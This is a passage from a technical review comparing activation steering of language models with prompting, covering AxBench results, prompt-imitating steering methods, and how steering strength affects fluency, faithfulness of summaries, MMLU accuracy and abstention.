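| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered far better than every steering vector. Among the vectors, how well one detected a concept poorly predicted how well it steered. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

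ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. The vector's dot product with the activations measures the concept, and adding the vector to the activations steers the model. ReFT-r1 was among the best detectors and easily the best of the steering vectors, so one vector can do both well, at least when it is trained for both.

AxBench may be a favourable test for prompting. Its concepts come from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. These labels often describe particular words, and a model can easily follow an instruction to include a named topic in its answer. The results may not carry over to tone or personality. Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while ReFT-r1 didn't improve.

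#### A reply on sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels caused much of the poor performance of sparse autoencoders. They relabelled features using tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", for instance, gets that label. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result for several of the sites, though still below prompting.

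The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The Stack Exchange tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Comparing steering with prompting on the same tags is more informative. Steering expressed the concept almost as well, so most of its remaining disadvantage must come from fluency or relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen accordingly describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

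Choosing a separate steering strength for each feature probably doesn't explain the improvement. They present this as another departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues write that they also chose the strength separately for every concept in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection doesn't apply if someone wants a model to talk about baseball. It matters more if the aim is to find out whether a feature represents baseball, because the feature can do so even if a prompt is a better way to change the text.

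### Training steering to imitate a prompt

Prompting, like steering, changes a model's activations. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, generated a reply with an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's effect. This effect was large at some tokens and very small at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

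Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), therefore learns how hard to push at each token:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

Here h is the activation, z the steering vector and α the overall strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose w = (1, 0), b = −1, z = (0, 2) and α = 1. A token with activation (3, 1) gets a push of (0, 4), while a token with activation (0.5, 1) gets none. So w acts as a detection direction for tokens where the prompt would have had a strong effect. The method learns w and z separately, so it doesn't assume they point the same way.

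The version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that worked best overall steers at every layer, with vectors trained to bring the activations as close as possible to those under the prompt. They tested it on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores measure how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

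| Model | Difference of means, one layer | Constant vectors trained to imitate, all layers | PSR, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

PSR did better than prompting in all three models, though only narrowly in the two Llama models. Constant vectors trained the same way did about as well as PSR, so most of its improvement over the difference of means doesn't depend on varying the strength by token. Varying the strength helped more, by 9–25 points, when steering was limited to one layer.

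On AxBench, PSR scored 0.871 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 in Gemma-2-9B, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. These are among the first results in which steering beats prompting on AxBench, although PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant in the smaller model. *MetaSteer* (2026), which adapts the projections inside attention heads to the context, also reports higher AxBench scores than its baselines, and lists prompting as the best earlier method on that benchmark.

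Steering's advantage didn't extend reliably to instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. In Gemma-2-9B, prompting satisfied 85.7% of these instructions and the best steering method 71.9%. In the three other models the gap was smaller, and steering was ahead in two. Combining steering with prompting worked better than either alone. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised success in Gemma-2-9B to 93.1%, and in Mistral-7B from 61.8% to 85.5%, although coherence in Mistral fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

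Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method can outperform the prompt it imitates because they trained it only on replies in which the prompt worked. For the personality traits, they filtered out replies that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, using the same judges that later scored the results. This gave the steering method a chance to learn which replies the judges score highly. The prompt would have had a similar chance if they had used the judges to choose the best of many instructions.

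They also checked how closely the steered activations resembled the prompted ones, using

relative error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

where each Δ is the change from the unsteered activation. A value of 0 is a perfect imitation, and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering at one layer had an error above 1 at that layer, which fell below 1 in later layers. PSR did much better. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to those under the prompt than the activations under two equivalent prompts were to each other.

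Shih and colleagues' function vectors worked without recreating the model's own activations, but training can evidently produce steered activations close to those. However, the comparison covers only text that the prompted model wrote, and the training objective directly rewards similar activations. The comparison doesn't show that a vector found by circuit discovery would also produce similar activations.

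### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of steering with prompting should use a good prompt and tune both methods equally. Researchers often search over layers, strengths or heads for steering but write only one prompt template. In AxBench, for example, they could equalize the tuning by writing 14 prompts for each concept and choosing among them with the same five questions used to choose among the 14 steering strengths.

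Scores for other baselines also vary between papers. Wu and colleagues' LoRA scored about 0.64 in Gemma-2-2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on AxBench with the same model, after choosing the learning rate for each concept using the other 499 concepts. The setups may differ in other ways, but the gap is larger than many of the differences between methods that researchers draw conclusions from.

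Fluency should also be equal. A minimum fluency score doesn't ensure this, because a method can trade any fluency above the minimum for a stronger effect. Guardieiro and colleagues required an average of only 1 out of 2 when they chose settings, which most of the prompted text easily exceeded. Raising the minimum can remove concepts from the comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applied minimum scores for fluency and relevance to 50 AxBench concepts. At 1.0, all 50 remained for every method. Above 1.2, the strongest steering methods lost the most concepts, and by 1.7 the methods had no concept in common. Adjusting the steering strength until coherence matches, as Heyman and Vandeputte did, avoids both problems.

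Saurez and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity under GPT-2 Large. Perplexity was lower with steering (13.4 compared with 17.0), which they interpret as greater fluency. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so they would need ratings of coherence and relevance to confirm this.

Finally, the same judge should score both methods without favouring either. Jørgensen and Hansen found that some answers got a concept score of 0 even though they clearly contained the target topic. In a small trial, students tended to give some higher ratings than the automatic judge did, but the trial didn't show a clear bias towards one method. Diallo and colleagues collected human ratings and classifier scores for the same emotion-steered texts. Doing the same for prompted texts would show whether people and classifiers agree on which method works better.

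A single success rate also doesn't measure how well one can control the intensity of an emotion. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that increasing the strength of a vector steadily increased the emotion in the text, which may be harder to do with words such as "slightly" and "very". Bas and Novak's results suggest this has a limit, since the behaviours they tested usually peaked at moderate strengths and then weakened as the text became incoherent. Within that limit, finer control could be a reason to use steering even where a prompt has a higher success rate.

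## Factual accuracy under steering

Saurez and colleagues conclude that their emotion steering preserves factual accuracy. On the prompts that ask for a fact, Llama 3.2-1B was right 89.6% of the time on average with steering, and 90.1% with an instruction such as "Answer with joy:". The steered average combines very different results for the five emotions:

| Emotion | Factual accuracy, steered | Perplexity, steered | Perplexity, prompted |
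|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 100% | 12.93 | 15.76 |
| Anger | 96% | 11.12 | 10.50 |
| Surprise | 93% | 15.72 | 22.86 |
| Sadness | 81% | 13.95 | 18.09 |
| Disgust | 78% | 13.14 | 17.95 |

They don't state how many questions they asked. If the number was the same for every emotion, it was probably 27, because no other number below 54 gives all five percentages. The model would then have answered 78 of 81 questions correctly for joy, anger and surprise, but only 43 of 54 for sadness and disgust, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with prompting is less certain because, with 135 answers per method, the measured difference of 0.5 points would be consistent with a true loss of 7 points.

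Accuracy under prompting is not reported for each emotion, so it is unclear why accuracy was 78% under steering towards disgust. If prompting the model to answer with disgust also lowered accuracy to 78%, the cause would be disgust itself, or at least this model's version of it, whereas if prompted accuracy was 95%, the cause would be steering. Accuracy without any emotion is not reported either, so both methods may have lowered it. The 96% accuracy for anger is weak evidence that steering preserves factual accuracy, since steering towards anger rarely produced text that the classifier labelled as angry.

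Some of the errors were corrupted names. Under sadness and disgust, the model wrote "Alexander Bonniweeper" for Alexander Graham Bell and "Albert Sissoar" for Albert Einstein. Saurez and colleagues suggest that sounds associated with the emotion get into the names. Both first names are right, so the model had probably retrieved the right person before steering altered the surname, but two examples are too few to tell how common this kind of error was. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that steering can disrupt factual recall, especially for negative emotions.

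Perplexity gives no warning of these errors. For sadness and disgust, the two emotions with the lowest accuracy, it was clearly lower with steering than with prompting. For anger it was slightly higher, although 96% of the answers were right. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability of the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))

Suppose a reply of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 13.0 and credits Bell with inventing the telephone. Replacing "Bell" with "Edison", a token seven times less probable, raises the perplexity only to about 13.3. A few sad clichés elsewhere in the reply could easily offset this increase. Saurez and colleagues also report the median perplexity, which may hardly change even if a fifth of the replies get worse.

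A model that answers every direct question correctly can still fail factually in other ways. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* found that steering Llama-3.1-8B toward either joy or anger made it less likely to correct a false statement in a question. A model steered toward joy might therefore name the inventor of the telephone correctly when asked, but go along with a user who names the wrong person.

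### Summaries that depart from their source

Factual errors are easier to find in summaries, because readers can check a summary against the original text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their steering vectors were differences of means, and a strength of 1 adds the full difference.

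In one check, GPT-5 mini rated summaries from 0 to 1 at different strengths of readability steering, where positive strengths should make the text simpler. The last column is the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words divided by the total number of pairs. This ratio falls when a text repeats itself.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to source | Fluency | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
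| −5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

A steering strength of 0.5 simplifies the text with almost no loss of faithfulness. Raising it to 2 makes the text no simpler and lowers faithfulness from 0.91 to 0.69. Making the text more complex requires stronger steering, but most of that change also happens by a strength of −1, before faithfulness drops sharply.

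Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage as steering strength increases. At first, the model invents details that suit the target. One article was about criticism of the airline Finnair, which had denied flying over Ukraine after the MH17 disaster and then had to backtrack. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". At higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the target. Steering towards toxicity led almost directly to this repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had no visible effect on toxicity below a strength of 2, and the toxic text that appeared from that point was mostly repetitive.

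They also had people count contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting, using Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Steering strength | Sentiment, 1B model | Sentiment, 8B model | Readability, 1B model | Readability, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Seven of the eight steered counts are higher than the unsteered ones, and the eighth is equal. The counts are too small to give reliable rates, but the larger increases for sentiment make sense, because making a summary of bad news cheerful is more likely to change the facts than using simpler words.

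#### Adding a prompt

Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but it gave less control than steering, at least in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama-3.2-1B's news summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt for positive sentiment. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Steering therefore gave clearly more control than prompting only at a strength of 2, which also damages the text. In larger models, the two methods gave about the same control.

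Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining moderate steering with a prompt for the same property. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about ±0.5 at steering strengths of ±0.5, while steering alone needed strengths of about ±1.5 to do the same. In the readability ratings above, faithfulness was 0.91–0.92 at strengths of ±0.5 and 0.72–0.84 at ±1.5. If sentiment behaves similarly, the prompt produces much of the effect and allows steering at strengths that do little harm.

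Above a strength of about 1, combining steering with a matching prompt lowered quality more than steering alone did. The human count of contradictions covered only steering without a matching prompt, so it's unclear whether the combined method produces fewer invented facts for the same change in sentiment. Prompting for optimistic viewpoints might also encourage some invention.

### General knowledge and steering strength

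Summarization tasks test whether a model stays faithful to a supplied text, while benchmarks such as MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects, test what it can recall without one. The losses from steering range from almost nothing to most of the model's ability.

The clearest comparison is in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), which averages the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, two sets of science questions and a test of commonsense reasoning. Without steering, the average was 70.7%.

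| Steering | One attribute | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 62.3% | 41.6% | 39.2% |
| Strength adapted to the context | 68.1% | 63.9% | 61.2% |

Guessing would give about 31% accuracy, so constant steering towards two attributes removed roughly three quarters of the models' advantage over guessing. Adding the second vector reduced accuracy much more than adding the first. This would happen if accuracy changes little until steering reaches a certain strength and then falls quickly, as the quality of the summaries did.

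*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) varies the strength of a single vector, for the concept "evil", and finds that MMLU accuracy falls as the strength rises. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the effect on MMLU accuracy depends on the steering method. On Llama-3.3-70B, one method stays within about 3 points of the unsteered score at every strength tested, while another loses 16 points at its normal operating strength when steering towards honesty.

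Some studies found that steering hardly reduced accuracy. In *YaPO* (2026), vectors that adapt a model's answers to different cultures left MMLU scores close to the baseline with every steering method tested. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports preserved MMLU performance when steering along moral concepts. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of studies that found larger losses, because a steering strength of 1 can mean a full difference of means in one paper and a vector of length 1 in another. Plotting the loss in knowledge against the change in the target behaviour would be more useful than comparing results by strength.

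*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and averages eleven side effects on language quality, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target. Every activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects on average. The strongest example is the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which beat prompting on AxBench. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.12 after each side effect was rescaled by its range. This average weights factual knowledge no more than fluency or social bias, so a method could score well on it and still make the model less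 factually accurate.

The effect of steering on factual accuracy depends on what the vector represents as well as its strength. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. Steering sharply reduced accuracy on factual knowledge, while accuracy on formal logic often held up better. This is roughly what one would expect from a vector meant to make a model ignore content.

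A lower MMLU score doesn't prove that steering erased knowledge. Steering can change which of the letters A to D a model favors, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the model might still give the right answer in its own words. MMLU also usually has no option to decline, so it can't distinguish a model that has become more likely to decline from one that can no longer recall the fact.

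### Steering a model to say "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tested this distinction with 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B each gave one main answer (always choosing the most probable token) and five randomly sampled answers to every question, and could reply "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker then sorted the wrong main answers:

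- A *reachable error* is one where at least one sampled answer was correct.
- An *uncertain error* has no correct answer among the samples, and at most two of them repeat the wrong one.
- A *confident error* has no correct answer among the samples, and at least four of them repeat the wrong one.

The steering vector was the mean activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the mean on questions where at least one was. The model had declined to answer most questions in the first group, so the vector mainly separates declining from answering correctly. The table gives the percentage-point increase in "I don't know" answers. The figures in brackets are for a random vector with the same side effect on neutral text.

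| Unsteered answer | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 (+7) | +30 (+9) | +18 (+1) |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering mostly removed answers in which the model had low confidence. When Sadeghi and Becker increased the strength of random vectors, these also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones, so part of this pattern would occur with almost any disturbance. The "unknown" vector's advantage is that it produces many more abstentions at the same level of side effects.

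Steering with the "unknown" vector rarely helped a model find the right answer. It corrected 11% of the reachable errors in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. Random vectors corrected 6% in Llama and 6% and 9% in the other two. Across all three models, the "unknown" vector corrected about 10 of 139 errors and random vectors about 9. Sadeghi and Becker interpret these corrections as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied.

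The experiment therefore changed how readily the models answered but, as far as one can tell, not what they could recall. Such a change alone can make a model look more accurate. If a model answers ten questions and gets six right, its accuracy is 60%. If it then declines two of the questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 75%, although it still gets only six right.

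The vector was built to produce abstention, so these results don't rule out using steering to improve recall. The error types are also approximate. If a model gives the right answer 15% of the time, five samples will all miss it 44% of the time. Some "uncertain errors" were therefore questions the model could sometimes answer.

Steering lost a small percentage of the correct answers, but there were many more of these than uncertain errors. In Llama, steering turned about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident errors into abstentions, but it also made the model decline 63 questions it had answered correctly. The tradeoff was much better in Gemma, where steering turned about 60 uncertain errors, 12 confident errors and 5 correct answers into abstentions.

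### Lower strength and fewer places

The simplest way to limit damage is to steer less. As the readability ratings show, this often weakens the intended effect only slightly, because the effect can level off before the damage becomes serious. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, one probe vector was added at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Raising its strength from 0.55 to 0.80 increased the share of replies with the intended emotion from 73% to 92%, but lowered coherence from 4.0 to 1.7 out of 5. Yang and colleagues also found that some weak interventions slightly improved abilities unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that side effects depend on the vector's direction as well as on how much the model is disturbed.

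Steering at fewer layers can also help. The same emotion study took vectors from probes trained on GoEmotions and added them either at every layer or only at layers 16 and 17. Steering at every layer produced the intended emotion in 70% of replies, with a coherence score of 1.2. Steering at only the two layers produced it in 75% of replies, with a much higher coherence score of 3.9, though the paper lists only selected settings.

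There is less evidence that steering fewer attention heads protects factual accuracy. Saurez and colleagues steered 25 of 512 heads, and the model still got about a fifth of the factual answers wrong when steered for sadness or disgust. They don't report factual accuracy for other numbers of heads. In Tallini and colleagues' experiments, steering 3–5% of the heads raised perplexity considerably, perhaps because the method concentrated all the steering on them. Using fewer heads probably protects facts only if the total steering strength is also lower or the chosen heads affect little besides the behavior being steered.

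### Steering only when it is needed

*PERSONA* (2026) describes a method that predicts a suitable steering strength for each input. On MMLU, the method chose strengths near zero. This is useful in practice, since a model that answers a history question in a neutral tone may not need steering. However, a stable MMLU score then doesn't show that the vectors are harmless at full strength, because the method barely steered the model.

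When steering summaries, Braun and colleagues measured how far each token's activation lay along the line between the two class means, and did not steer tokens whose activations were already past the target class's mean. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but usually weakened the intended effect.

Sadeghi and Becker's test of this idea is more informative because it includes a fair alternative. They trained a probe to predict, before the model answers, whether any of its six answers would be correct, and steered the model only on questions the probe flagged. For comparison, they also flagged questions by the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Each cell gives the increase in abstentions on uncertain errors, in percentage points, followed by the number of correct answers lost.

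| Model | Steer every question | Steer if the probe fires | Steer if entropy is high | Steer every question, more weakly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4 / 63 | 28.9 / 21 | 40.0 / 29 | 24.9 / 21 |
| Qwen | 30.1 / 14 | 25.2 / 4 | 22.8 / 6 | 12.2 / 4 |
| Gemma | 18.3 / 5 | 17.4 / 4 | 18.0 / 4 | 15.0 / 4 |

The last column uses a steering strength at which the model loses as many correct answers as it does with the probe method. With these losses equal, selective steering worked better in all three models, and about twice as well in Qwen. The target set in advance was to keep at least 80% of the benefit of steering every question while losing no more than half as many correct answers. The probe met this target only in Qwen, and entropy met it only in Llama, so the trained probe was not clearly better than entropy, which can be read directly from the output. In Gemma, steering every question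 lost only five correct answers, so selective steering had few losses to prevent.

The detector and the steering vector do different jobs here, and they don't need to share a direction. The detector does need to fire on the right tokens. The method that lost 16 MMLU points on Llama-3.3-70B also steered selectively, changing only tokens that fell on the wrong side of an honesty boundary. But neutral tokens fell on that side too, so the method intervened on ordinary questions that needed no correction.

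### A fixed side-effect budget

One can also set a limit on side effects and choose each vector's strength to meet it, as Sadeghi and Becker did when they compared directions at equal KL divergence on neutral text. This shows which vector has the largest intended effect within the limit, as in the comparison with random vectors above.

Such a divergence budget is a less reliable safeguard for facts. For the "unknown" vector, the budget was 0.0012 in Llama and 0.0018 in Gemma, so Llama's predictions on neutral text changed less. Yet Llama lost 7.5% of its correct answers and Gemma only 0.8%. Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on a task. The divergence is also measured only for the next token, whereas errors can build up over a long reply.

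The choice of neutral text matters for the same reason. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with a difference of means and scored the relevance of its answers from 0 to 2. Steering lowered the score by 0.27 for English prompts, but by an average of 0.61 for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. A limit on side effects set using English sentences would miss much of that damage. Selective steering creates a similar problem. If the detector rarely fires on neutral sentences, the measured side effect will be small even if the steering is strong whenever it does fire.

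A limit on steering strength that is meant to protect factual accuracy should be tested on factual questions. One could choose the largest strength at which the model still correctly answers, say, 98% of the questions it got right without steering, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately. For emotion steering, the test should also include questions about names, where some of the errors appeared, and statements with false premises.
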